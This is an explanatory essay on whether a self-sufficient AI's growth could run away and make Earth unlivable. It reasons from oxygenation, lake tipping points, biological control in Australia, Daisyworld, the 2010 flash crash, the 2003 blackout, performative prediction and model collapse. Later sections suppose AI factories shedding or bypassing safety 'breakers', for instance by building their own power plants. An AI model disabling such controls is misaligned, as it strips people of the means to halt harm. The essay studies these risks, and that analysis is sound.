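For the first two billion years of the Earth's history, the air contained almost no oxygen. Cyanobacteria are microbes that use sunlight to split water, and they release oxygen as waste. About 2.4 billion years ago, this oxygen began to build up. According to *The Great Oxygenation Event as a consequence of ecological dynamics* (Olejarz, Iwasa and colleagues, 2021), it rose from less than a hundred-thousandth of today's level to between 1% and 10% of it. This is the closest known case to what Landry and Ellen fear, because a side effect of some organisms' growth remade the surface of the planet and poisoned other organisms.

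Olejarz and colleagues model the change as a competition between cyanobacteria and older bacteria that used dissolved iron instead of water. Both needed phosphate. Where iron was plentiful, the older bacteria had the advantage. But cyanobacteria release oxygen, which turns dissolved iron into rust. As cyanobacteria multiplied, they left less iron for the older bacteria and more phosphate for themselves, so they multiplied further and released more oxygen.

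In this model, the loop can produce gradual or sudden change, depending on how quickly rocks and volcanic gases remove oxygen. In one example, oxygen removal is set at 100 (all figures are in the model's own units). As the iron supply falls from about 90 to 83, the two groups coexist in changing proportions, and more iron would reverse the shift. With removal at 80, cyanobacteria take over abruptly once the iron supply drops below about 90, and the iron users return only if it rises above about 99. Because of this dependence on the past, called hysteresis, raising the supply back to just above 90 would not undo the change.

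The whole process of oxygenation was extremely slow. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, estimates that about half a billion years passed between the first oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the lasting rise in oxygen. He writes that once oxygen passed a few parts per million, the increase would have been rapid and permanent. "Rapid" here means rapid on a geological timescale. Alcott, Mills and colleagues (2026), in *A nutrient control on oxygenation dynamics during Earth's Great Oxidation Episode*, date the episode to between 2.43 and 2.06 billion years ago, a span of some 370 million years.

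The speed of the change depended on the planet's stores of iron, volcanic gases and phosphorus, which took hundreds of millions of years to shift. Slow reproduction can't explain the pace, because if a single bacterium and all its descendants divided once a day, they would outweigh the Earth in about 132 days.

Phosphorus also limited the loop. Alcott and colleagues infer from South African rocks that melting glaciers washed phosphorus into the sea, where it fed the cyanobacteria. The extra oxygen weathered rocks on land and released sulphate, which helped free more phosphorus from the sea floor. When the sulphate ran low, iron minerals trapped phosphorus again and oxygen production fell. *Marine phosphorus and atmospheric oxygen were coupled during the Great Oxidation Event* presents chemical evidence from other parts of the world that also suggests phosphorus and oxygen rose and fell together.

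*Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* (Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues, 2025) introduces a collection that includes a model in which oxygen took longer to rise the earlier oxygen-producing photosynthesis evolved. This happened because dead organisms carried phosphorus into sediments that could not weather until oxygen arrived. After the rise, reactions with rocks may have held oxygen at around a tenth of its present level. *Adaptation to life on land at high O2* notes that oxygen stayed low for almost two billion years.

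Nothing inside the loop could have stopped the rise in oxygen. A cyanobacterium that gave up splitting water would have lost its source of energy while its neighbours went on producing oxygen. Organisms that breathe oxygen now consume nearly all that photosynthesis releases, but this limit may not have existed yet. *Oxygen reductase origin followed the great oxidation event* argues that the enzymes for breathing oxygen evolved only after that event. A larger supply of iron or volcanic gases from outside the loop could have delayed the change.

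How many organisms died is very uncertain. *Early‐Branching Cyanobacteria Grow Faster and Upregulate Superoxide Dismutase Activity* repeats the common view that oxygen caused large-scale extinction among organisms that could not tolerate it. But *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation* calls the evidence for mass extinction among microbes of that time "scant" and infers the deaths mainly from oxygen's toxicity. Severe ice ages may have killed many more. Watson explains that oxygen probably removed methane, a greenhouse gas, from the air, and that ice reached close to the equator.

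The rise of oxygen took away most of the territory of microbes that can't tolerate it, but as a group they survive in mud, in deep water and in the guts of animals. It also made animals possible.

### Organisms that change their own selection

Biologists use the term niche construction for the way organisms alter the conditions under which selection acts on them. Richard Lewontin, whose conditions for selection AI components could also meet, summarised the idea in 1983 with two equations:

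dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(O, E)

O stands for the organisms and E for their environment. In the older view, the equation for the environment was dE/dt = g(E), so organisms adapted to an environment that changed independently of them. When O also appears in that equation, the organisms and their environment form an external feedback loop.

Beavers are the usual example. A family builds a dam within weeks, and the resulting pond protects its lodge and lets the animals swim to more trees. The young inherit the pond, where good swimmers and dam builders do better. The loop stops growing when the beavers run out of suitable streams or trees, and people can stop it sooner by breaching the dam.

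Niche construction can also kill the organisms that do it. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Jeff Gore and his colleagues grew a soil bacterium that changed the acidity of its surroundings so much that the whole population died within about a day. The bacteria had no way to sense the danger and stop. Faster growth made extinction more likely, and antibiotics could save the population by slowing its growth.

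Richard Dawkins objects to using one term for everything organisms do to their surroundings. He would reserve the term for changes that selection has shaped, such as a beaver's dam, and he treats the release of oxygen as a by-product. A dam mostly benefits the family that builds it, so selection can improve dams. But oxygen spread around the world and reached every microbe, including those whose ancestors had produced none.

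Cyanobacteria therefore show how growth can do damage that selection never favoured, as the waste heat of AI components might. They spread because splitting water gave them energy, and their waste changed the planet as a side effect. To argue from such side effects, Landry and Ellen would have to show that the by-products of machine growth are deadly to people, instead of assuming that those by-products would match what machines need.

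### Shallow lakes that flip

Some shallow lakes have two stable states, clear and cloudy. In a clear lake, light reaches plants on the bottom. The plants hold the mud in place and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae, which keeps the water clear. If fertiliser or sewage adds enough phosphorus, algae cloud the water and the plants die. Wind and bottom-feeding fish then stir up the bare mud, which keeps the water cloudy.

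A simple model of this change follows the amount of phosphorus in the water, x:

rate of change of x = input − x + x⁸/(1 + x⁸)

The input is the phosphorus that arrives from land, and −x is the loss to outflow and burial. The last term is the phosphorus that returns from the mud. This term is close to zero when x is below about 0.6 and close to its maximum of 1 when x is above about 1.5. The table shows where x settles as the input slowly rises from 0.3 to 0.7 and then slowly falls.

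| Input | x while the input rises | x while the input falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | 1.57 |
| 0.7 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

The lake flips when the input passes 0.66, but it does not recover until the input falls below 0.39. Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands behaved similarly. It turned cloudy around 1970, when phosphorus rose to roughly 0.2 milligrams per litre, and became clear again in the 1990s, after the concentration had fallen to about half that.

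The lake can only become so turbid, because algae eventually shade one another and run short of nutrients. It does not return to the clear state on its own, but people can sometimes restore it by removing most of the fish for a short time, which keeps the water clear long enough for plants to regrow. This crude method requires little detailed knowledge of the lake, though many lakes become cloudy again within about ten years if their phosphorus remains high.

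Acting before the flip would be easier, and there is a theoretical reason to expect a warning. As a tipping point approaches, the balancing processes weaken and the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In the one-line control model, the gain a moves towards 1. A disturbance shrinks to an eighth of its size in three steps when a = 0.5, but takes about 20 steps to shrink that much when a = 0.9. If random disturbances keep arriving, the variance of x is proportional to 1/(1 − a²), so it is about four times as large at 0.9 as at 0.5. Each measurement also becomes more similar to the one before.

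Ecologists have tested warning signs of runaway change in whole lakes. Stephen Carpenter and his colleagues gradually added largemouth bass to a small lake in Michigan to change its food web, and detected warning signs more than a year before the change was complete. In a later experiment, the researchers slowly fertilised a lake and stopped when the warning signs passed limits they had set in advance. The algae soon declined to the level of an unfertilised lake nearby, while another lake that they kept fertilising developed a large bloom.

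The researchers knew what was changing in these lakes and measured it often. In long records from other lakes, the same signs appeared before some abrupt changes but not others, and a sudden shock can flip a lake without any slowing down beforehand. Ecologists also dispute how common the two states are. Thomas Davidson and his colleagues analysed some 900 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States and found that their long-term averages did not separate into clear and turbid groups. Warning signs are therefore useful when someone knows which variable to watch, and Landry and Ellen think an AI could not solve that part of the problem.

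### Two attempts at biological control in Australia

In 1935, scientists working for the sugar industry took about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii to Queensland to eat the beetles damaging sugar cane. They bred the toads and released the young. The toads hardly affected the beetles, whose larvae live underground, but they ate many other things and multiplied. A female can lay thousands of eggs at a time, and the toads' poison kills many of the animals that would otherwise eat them, such as quolls and large lizards. The Australian government stopped further releases for a few months after an entomologist objected, but then allowed them again.

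Cane toads in Australia first spread at about 10 kilometres a year, but by the early 2000s they were advancing at about 50. Part of the reason is that only fast-moving toads reach the front, where they breed with one another and produce even faster offspring. The spread can keep accelerating this way even if fast toads leave no more young than slow ones, although selection usually requires such an advantage.

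Dry country limits the toads, and their numbers sometimes fall after they have spread through an area. Some predators have learned to avoid them. Fences around artificial ponds can block their advance through dry regions where they have no other water. But the toads are too numerous and widespread to remove from the continent with current methods, although people could have kept them out in 1935 by not importing them.

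Prickly pear, a cactus from the Americas, was a larger problem at the time. Settlers had planted it in hedges, and by the 1920s it covered around 25 million hectares of eastern Australia. Birds spread the seeds, and cutting the cactus down could create more plants because broken pieces took root. Scientists searched the Americas for insects that ate it and tested whether they would also attack crops. In 1925 they imported about 3,000 eggs of an Argentine moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, whose caterpillars eat the cactus from the inside. By the early 1930s, the moth had destroyed most of the dense stands.

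Both the toad and the moth were controllers that could multiply, but only the moth depended on its target. More cactus led to more moths, which led to less cactus and then to fewer moths. This is a balancing loop, and the cactus and the moth both still survive in Australia in small numbers. Because the toads could live on other food, their numbers did not fall when they failed to control the beetles, and the sugar growers had no way to stop them.

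Whether the moth was safe depended on where it lived. People later introduced it to the Caribbean, and by 1989 it had reached Florida, where it now attacks native cacti. The Australian tests had established that the moth would leave crops alone, but they could not rule out harm on a continent with valuable native cacti.

### How selection and environment can stabilise each other

Life sometimes seems to keep the Earth habitable, an idea James Lovelock called the Gaia hypothesis. Critics objected that life could do this only with foresight or through natural selection among planets. In 1983, Lovelock and Andrew Watson answered with Daisyworld, a model of an imaginary planet where life regulates the temperature without either.

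Only dark and white daisies live on this planet. Both grow best at 22.5 °C and can't grow below 5 °C or above 40 °C. Dark daisies absorb more sunlight than bare ground, so they are warmer than their surroundings, while white ones reflect more and stay cooler. The regulation works as follows:

1. When the sun is weak, dark daisies grow faster because they are warmer.
2. As they spread, the planet absorbs more sunlight and warms up.
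3. The warmth starts to favour white daisies, which take over some of the ground.
4. White daisies reflect sunlight and cool the planet, which limits their own advantage.
5. The two settle in proportions that let them grow at the same rate.

If the sun then brightens, white daisies gain ground and offset most of the extra heat. With the constants that Lovelock and Watson used, the equations give these approximate results:

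| Sunlight | Temperature without daisies | Temperature with daisies | Dark cover | White cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11 °C | 25 °C | 55% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 27 °C | 22 °C | 27% | 40% |
| 1.2 | 41 °C | 20 °C | 10% | 58% |

The daisies even overcompensate slightly, so the planet cools as its sun brightens, although no daisy measures the planet's temperature or has a target value for it. Alicea and colleagues suggest Daisyworld as an example of a good regulator, and note that it reaches a stable balance without necessarily finding the best one.

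This regulation fails at about 1.56 times the standard sunlight, when white daisies can no longer grow fast enough to replace those that die. As they disappear, the planet absorbs more heat, which kills the rest, and the temperature jumps from about 31 °C to 62 °C. White daisies can't return until sunlight falls to about 1.22 times the standard. A system can therefore regulate itself well through a long period of rising stress and then collapse suddenly.

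The main criticism of Daisyworld is that its assumptions guarantee that the daisies will regulate the climate. A daisy's colour has the same effect on its own temperature as on the planet's, so whatever helps the daisy also helps to regulate the climate. Real organisms often lack this link. In a later version by other researchers, the daisies could evolve to prefer the temperature they had, and the regulation disappeared. If life can adapt to any climate, selection no longer favours the plants that would restore the old one.

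Donoghue and colleagues summarise the wider dispute. Some researchers now argue that selection can act on whole ecosystems or nutrient cycles by favouring those that persist, even if they don't reproduce. Others reply that there has only ever been one biosphere, so selection had no population to act on, and that an active planet can settle into a steady state without help from life. A further view is that young planets tend to become uninhabitable and that life survives only where it happens to stabilise the climate early.

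Life's survival on Earth is weak evidence for any of these views. Watson warns that reasoning from our own planet is subject to observer bias. If life destroyed itself on 99 planets out of 100, any observers would live on the hundredth and find a long history of survival there. We therefore can't infer from life's survival on Earth that a new kind of runaway growth would also settle in time.

Daisyworld shows that selection and environmental feedback can produce stability, so in the debate about AI, Landry and Ellen can't infer runaway change from the presence of a loop alone. They would have to show that what helps a component locally tends to make the wider environment worse for people. But the two kinds of daisy need the same temperature, whereas machines and people have quite different needs, so a self-regulating planet of machines could settle in a state where no person could live.

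### Which features carry over to AI components

The oxygen case shows that how fast something copies itself is a poor guide to how fast it changes a planet. AI components could copy themselves much faster than any organism, at least as software. But to cause an equally large change in Landry's 500 years instead of 370 million, a self-sufficient AI would have to move matter about 740,000 times as fast.

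Industry moves matter much faster than microbes did. People have raised the carbon dioxide in the air by about half since 1850, as a side effect of burning fuel. Some dangerous changes could therefore realistically happen over a few centuries, though their speed would depend on mines and power plants rather than on how quickly code spreads.

The comparison with AI components works well for shared needs. All cyanobacteria released oxygen, so their effects added up instead of cancelling out, as effects do in May's random ecosystem. Most computing hardware also needs electricity and gives off heat, whoever designed it and whatever it is for. But components that need the same materials would also compete for them and might suffer from one another's heat. The balance between these effects would determine where growth stopped, and people need it to stop while conditions are still within the narrow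 range they can tolerate.

The most important difference among these cases is probably whether the spreading organism depended on what it harmed. The moth needed the cactus, so its numbers fell when the cactus declined. Harm to the iron users did not restrain the cyanobacteria, which did not need them, and the same was true of the toads and the beetles. Today's AI systems rely on people as the moth relied on the cactus, but harm to people would not in itself restrain a self-sufficient AI.

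People would find it harder to survive in the ways that microbes survived the rise of oxygen. Microbes for which oxygen was poisonous could retreat into a few centimetres of mud, and their short generations gave them many chances to adapt. People need far more space, food and clean air, and 500 years is only about 20 human generations. Unlike microbes, people can build shelters and filter their air, but they would have to keep the shelters and filters working while the machines around them grew.

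There would also be no natural enemy to import. Insects had evolved to eat prickly pear, but nothing feeds on computer hardware. People would have to build a controller that multiplies, and it would need to stop multiplying when its target disappeared, or it might become a pest itself, as the cane toad did.

The AI's largest advantage over the organisms in these cases is foresight. None of them could predict the results of its growth or agree to limit it. The bacteria that poisoned their own flask would have survived if they had grown more slowly, and an AI that understood a similar danger could slow down. The fertilised lake in Michigan shows that this can work when someone measures the right variable, has set a limit in advance and controls the supply. With the cane toads, understanding the problem did little good once the last chance to keep them out had passed.

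## Runaway failures in markets and power grids

Markets and power grids resemble a large AI system more closely than lakes or toads do, because people designed their parts and many of those parts react automatically to one another within seconds. In the North American blackout of 2003 and the stock market crash of May 2010, most of the automated parts worked as their designers intended, but together they produced runaway failures.

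### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5% to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff at the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC, reconstructs the afternoon. Prices were already falling because of worries about European debt when the crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By 2:30 p.m., standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

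At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". On an earlier occasion, the company had taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that considered the price. This time it took 20 minutes, because the program became part of a reinforcing loop:

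1. The program sold contracts, and high-frequency traders (firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second) bought many of them.
2. These firms hold contracts only briefly, so they soon sold them again, often to one another.
3. The resales increased the trading volume.
4. The program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

If each contract the program sells leads to 12 contracts of trading in the next minute, the program then sells 9% of 12, or 1.08 contracts. The loop gain is above one, so the selling grows each minute. If each sale led to 10 contracts of trading, the gain would be 0.9 and the extra selling would fade. The program's designers had taken high volume as a sign of plenty of buyers, but much of the volume came from computers trading the same contracts among themselves.

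| Time | Events in the E-Mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The selling program starts. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price falls by about 3%. High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7%. |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses trading for five seconds. Offers to buy are below 1% of their level that morning. |
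| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price stabilises and then rises. |
| 2:51 | The selling program finishes. |

Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange caused the pause. According to FIA, a futures industry trade association, the exchange designed the software to interrupt cascades of stop-loss orders, instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level. One such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. During the pause, traders can submit new buy orders, which the exchange matches against the waiting sell orders.

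By 2:45, the program had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts. It sold most of the other 40,000 or so after the pause, while the price was rising. So the pause stopped the crash by giving buyers time to return, even though the program kept selling.

A second crisis followed in individual shares. The sudden fall in prices triggered automatic pauses in many trading firms' own systems at once. Staff had to check whether the prices were real and whether their systems could cope. Some firms resumed trading, but a significant number withdrew, which left few buyers. Some orders met placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use, so a few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

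The exchange's pause ended one crisis because it stopped everyone in the E-Mini market at once, which gave offers time to build up. The trading firms' pauses worsened the other crisis because each protected one firm but removed a buyer from a market that was still open.

### The dispute over what caused the crash

In *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined records of individual E-Mini trades and concluded that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. These traders often took the last few contracts available at the best price just before the price moved, which left slower traders with a worse one. This speeds up price changes by a few milliseconds in calm markets, but in a falling market it can deepen the fall and make it riskier for other firms to keep offering to buy. They therefore recommend more short trading pauses, followed by a coordinated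 reopening. The official account of what triggered the crash drew partly on their early analysis, so the two are not fully independent.

Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the futures regulator, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that the crash had "no one culprit". Others blamed currency movements, or firms that flooded exchanges with orders to slow their rivals down. In 2015, American prosecutors accused a British trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. The next year, he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders.

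These explanations differ mainly over what disturbed the market and how strongly. They are compatible with a feedback loop that amplified the disturbance. The same company's earlier sale shows that a large order does not always cause a crash.

According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked but might be too short if major news moved the market. A pause helps when prices have fallen because buyers are temporarily missing. But if the shares are now worth less, buyers won't return at the old price, however long the pause lasts.

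### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The blackout of August 2003 affected about 50 million people in eight American states and the Canadian province of Ontario. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. The main account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

The trouble began shortly after 14:14, when the alarm program in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stalled, so operators received no warning when equipment failed. At 14:41 the server running the program failed too. A backup server automatically took over, but it inherited the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had fixed the problem, but they did not check with the operators, and the alarms still did not work.

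Between 15:05 and 15:42, three major power lines short-circuited when they touched trees that had grown too tall. None was carrying more than its rated load, and the first was at only 44% of its limit. Each loss sent more power through the remaining lines. Other companies phoned FirstEnergy about possible problems, but its operators did not recognise how serious the situation was, and one dismissed a neighbouring utility's information as inaccurate or irrelevant.

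The cascade began at 16:05:57, when a relay disconnected another major line, although that line had no short circuit. A relay protects a line by measuring its current and voltage. A short circuit causes high current and low voltage, but so does a severe overload, and this relay could not distinguish between them. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that it "operated as it was designed to do". Disconnecting the line overloaded others, and their relays disconnected them too.

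Such a system can cope with several losses and then fail all at once. Suppose ten identical lines each carry 80 units of power and can each carry up to 100. If one line fails, the other nine carry about 89 units each. If a second fails, the other eight carry exactly 100. If a third fails, the remaining seven would each have to carry about 114, so they all disconnect. Operators could prevent this by cutting off customers who use 100 of the 800 units, because the seven lines could carry the other 700.

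In Ohio, the grid settled into a new balance after each of the early losses. At 16:08:59, lines began to fail much faster. By 16:10:39, power could reach Cleveland and Detroit only by a long route around Lake Erie, through New York and Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from about 300 megawatts to 3,700, then reversed within two seconds. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

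Once the cascade began, it was too late for people to stop it. Any growing deviation has to be corrected within a limited time, and by the final stage that limit was far shorter than a person's reaction time. But the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that automatically cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 might have prevented the blackout. That is about 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts the blackout affected.

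The relays in Ohio and Michigan also left people less time to act. Without them, some overloaded lines might have stayed in service for 20 or 30 minutes before they sagged into something below them. Generators made the shortage worse by disconnecting to protect themselves, much as the trading firms did in 2010, but this kept them from being damaged, so utilities could use them to restore power.

### Where the blackout stopped

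The cascade stopped without anyone deciding at the time where it should. The swings in voltage and current weakened with distance, and the dense high-voltage networks to the south and west could absorb them. Relays disconnected long lines between Pennsylvania and New York early, which helped separate the failing region from the rest of the grid.

The extra lines here shared the surge, so each carried less of it, even though a denser network might seem more dangerous under the small-gain theorem. The effect of extra connections therefore depends on whether they divide a disturbance or amplify it.

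Within the failing region, most of New England and Canada's Maritime provinces kept their power because they had enough generation to match demand. Load-shedding, which automatically cuts off some customers when there is too little power, also helped. In New York it cut off more than 10,600 megawatts of demand, but much of the state still lost power. The northeastern utilities had adopted load-shedding after a similar blackout in 1965, but many generators were set to disconnect in ways that undermined it.

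### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents, however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways operators do not expect or cannot see at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next, with little slack in between. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because someone can usually rearrange a cancelled lecture before it disrupts anything else.

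Perrow thought that extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding new interactions. FirstEnergy's backup server is a mild example, because it inherited the fault it was meant to guard against. Perrow also thought that complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of management, since complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise and tight coupling requires everyone to follow central instructions immediately.

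Perrow's theory is hard to test because complex interactions are easier to recognise after an accident than before one. Perrow himself classed power grids as tightly coupled but with fairly simple interactions. An accident that is "inevitable" in his sense can still be very rare.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that seemed to contradict him, such as air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. On a carrier, aircraft land on a short, moving deck beside fuel and weapons, but serious accidents are rare. The researchers attributed this to constant training, overlapping checks, and a habit of reporting small mistakes. In an emergency, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

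The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. As the Berkeley researchers might have expected, none of the weapons had ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. But Sagan found so many near misses that he thought Perrow's theory explained the record better.

Perrow's theory supports Landry and Ellen's premise that control is always incomplete, but not their conclusion, which requires a process that keeps growing. Perrow described accidents that happen from time to time. The Berkeley research shows that control can be much better than he expected, but that finding may not carry over to a self-sufficient AI. Sailors on a carrier have a strong reason to report mistakes because they could die in a fire on deck. Parts of an AI that did not depend on people would have no similar reason to prevent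 harm to people.

### Instability without mistakes

The physicist Dirk Helbing extended this concern to the whole world in *Globally Networked Risks and How to Respond* (2013), arguing that as connections between systems multiply and strengthen, the systems can become unstable even if skilled people with good data and technology do their best. A traffic jam that forms without an accident shows how this can happen. If each driver brakes 10% harder than the driver in front, a slowdown of 1 km/h grows to about 2.6 km/h after ten cars and 17 km/h after thirty. Every driver avoids a collision, but cars further back may have to stop.

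This is one of the stronger general arguments on Landry and Ellen's side, because it applies even when every part of the system is well made. But Helbing concluded that people should redesign such systems, and he recommended backups, more diverse parts, and divisions that let a network break into separate sections before a failure spreads. Strong connections can cause instability, but designers can often weaken them. In the traffic example, longer gaps between cars let each driver brake less hard than the one in front, so the slowdown fades.

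### The Boeing door

One reader of Petillo's summary pointed to the low failure rates of existing systems and added that people can operate them well within their limits and add backups, so that small errors cancel out. A defender of Landry and Ellen's argument responded with the example of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 that lost a panel covering an unused exit soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon, in January 2024. Investigators found that workers had removed the panel for a repair and had not put back its four bolts. The defender speculated that a text message might have distracted a worker at the wrong moment.

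Aviation as a whole still has a very low failure rate. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024, or roughly one in six million.

Even a low failure rate produces many failures when there are enough opportunities to fail. An AI that carried out a billion dangerous operations a day, each as safe as a flight, would have about 170 fatal accidents daily. That number would grow only if accidents caused further accidents. In aviation, a missing bolt on one aircraft does not loosen bolts on another. Aviation also has a balancing loop, in which accidents usually make later ones less likely because investigators find the cause and airlines correct it.

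In reply, Landry's side accepts that backups work well in aviation, but points out that aircraft software does not constantly change. This difference matters because the lessons of one accident might no longer apply if an AI redesigned its parts faster than it could investigate their failures.

### What a breaker needs

The exchange's pause was a breaker, something outside a loop that can interrupt it. A breaker needs a signal that something is wrong, the authority to stop the parts involved, and enough speed to act before the loop does serious damage. It must also be independent enough to keep working when those parts fail, and it must not depend on their continued growth.

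| Possible breaker | Signal | Speed | Authority | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange's pause in 2010 | Waiting orders that could cause a cascade | Automatic | Could stop all E-Mini trading | Ran separately from the traders' programs |
| FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 | Mostly lost with the alarms | Minutes | Could cut off customers | Relied on the failed computers |
| Load-shedding in 2003 | Signs of too little power | Automatic | Could cut off some customers | Generator settings undermined it |
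| The US aviation regulator in 2024 | A visible accident | About a day | Could ground similar aircraft | A separate agency, though Boeing staff did some checks for it |

The regulator took one day to respond, which was fast enough because missing bolts do not cause more bolts to go missing. The same response time would have been useless in the flash crash, which was over in less than an hour.

A circuit breaker can be software within the system it protects, as long as it is outside the feedback loop it interrupts. The software that triggered the exchange's pause was part of the financial system, but it was outside the loop between the selling program and the traders. A self-sufficient AI could therefore contain breakers for its own loops, such as a rule that closes factories wherever crops are failing.

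Landry and Ellen's argument implies that a self-sufficient AI would not keep safety systems such as circuit breakers, because Ellen expects selection to eliminate any that slow growth. Regulators can punish an exchange that removes its breakers, and investors can leave it, but people would have no such power over the AI. If the AI covered the whole planet, there might also be no unaffected region to contain the failure or help with repairs, unlike in the 2003 blackout.

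The more a breaker slows the factories' growth, the more strongly selection would act against it. If a breaker stops factories for five seconds a year, a variant without it gains an advantage of about one part in six million and would take around 87 million generations to go from one in a million to half the population. But a breaker that protected farmland might have to close factories for years in the places where they were growing fastest. If factories that ignored it multiplied twice as fast as the others, they could make the same gain in about 20 generations.

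Such a breaker would last longer if factories could not bypass it. Traders in 2010 could not ignore the exchange's pause, because every E-Mini trade had to go through the exchange. An AI could make all its factories depend on a shared power supply that a separate system could cut off. It would then have to stop factories from building their own power plants, even though a factory with its own plant would have an advantage whenever the shared supply was cut.

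## Feedback loops already seen among AI systems

No AI system runs its own factories, so nobody can measure the loop that Landry and Ellen describe. But researchers have measured several feedback loops between existing software and its surroundings. Some arise when a model changes the data that later models learn from, and others when many copies of a model affect one another.

### Models that change what they predict

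A bank that expects a customer to default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. Traffic and share-price forecasts can be performative too, because drivers and traders act on them.

Companies usually deal with the resulting shift by retraining the model on newer data. But the previous model helped produce those data, so retraining completes a loop. Suppose that 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the standard interest rate, and that each percentage point of predicted risk raises the actual default rate by a quarter of a point. The first model predicts 10%, and 12.5% of the borrowers default. The second predicts 12.5%, and 13.1% default. With further retraining, the rate settles at 13.3%. The loop gain is 0.25, and the feedback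 formula, 10/(1 − 0.25), gives the same total.

With a gain of 1.2, the predictions would rise from 10% to 22%, 36%, 54%, 74% and 99%, and the loop would stop only when every borrower defaulted.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for models with many adjustable parameters. If two versions of a model differ by some amount, retraining multiplies that difference by at most

εβ/γ

Here ε is how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit, β is how strongly the training signal responds to a shift in the data, and γ is how steeply the error rises as the model moves away from the best fit. Repeated retraining approaches a single stable model if the product is below one, but can fail to settle otherwise. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is always the opposite of the prediction, so the model alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A traffic app could cause something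 similar if every driver took the road it showed as clear.

A feedback loop that stabilizes can still do harm. In the bank example, a third more borrowers default than would have without the loop, but the bank would see only that its predictions were accurate.

The theorem also has strict assumptions, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that retraining is not guaranteed to settle if any of them fails. One is that the error rises steeply in every direction from a single best model, which is not true of large neural networks. Another is that the same model always produces the same data, which leaves out habits that build up over years. Perdomo and colleagues also expect that whoever runs the model will generally not know how the world responds to it. The condition therefore helps explain why such loops settle, but nobody can use it to certify a large language model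 in public use.

### Models trained on their own output

Language models learn from text on the web, and other language models now write some of that text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found that models in a series got worse when each learned from the output of the one before. This effect is known as model collapse. Nearly all the language models they trained this way tended to repeat phrases, according to Scimex's *Using AI to train AI could cause them to collapse*, a summary for journalists.

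When each model in a series learns from text written by the previous one, rare topics disappear first. Suppose a model mentions a certain disease in one sentence per thousand on average, and writes a thousand sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. In that case, if the successor learns only from those sentences, it and every later model in the series may never mention the disease.

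The outcome depends on what happens to the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) worked out how errors build up in a simple statistical model. If each generation's output replaces all earlier data, every generation adds as much error as the first, as in the control equation with a gain of exactly one. If the data accumulate instead, the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the data for the nth model, and it adds only 1/n² as much squared error as the first generation did. The total squared error is then proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, so it never exceeds 1.65 times the first generation's.

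The table shows the approximate squared error of later models, as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Model in the series | Only the last model's output | Only the last model's output, in growing amounts | All earlier data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10th | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100th | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

Producing more text slows the growth in error, but only keeping the old data stops it.

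Gerstgrasser and colleagues then tested this on small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. The error rose with every generation when each model's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old. Models that generate molecular structures behaved similarly. With models that generate faces, keeping the old data slowed the rise in error but did not stop it, and minor details such as glasses disappeared from the pictures.

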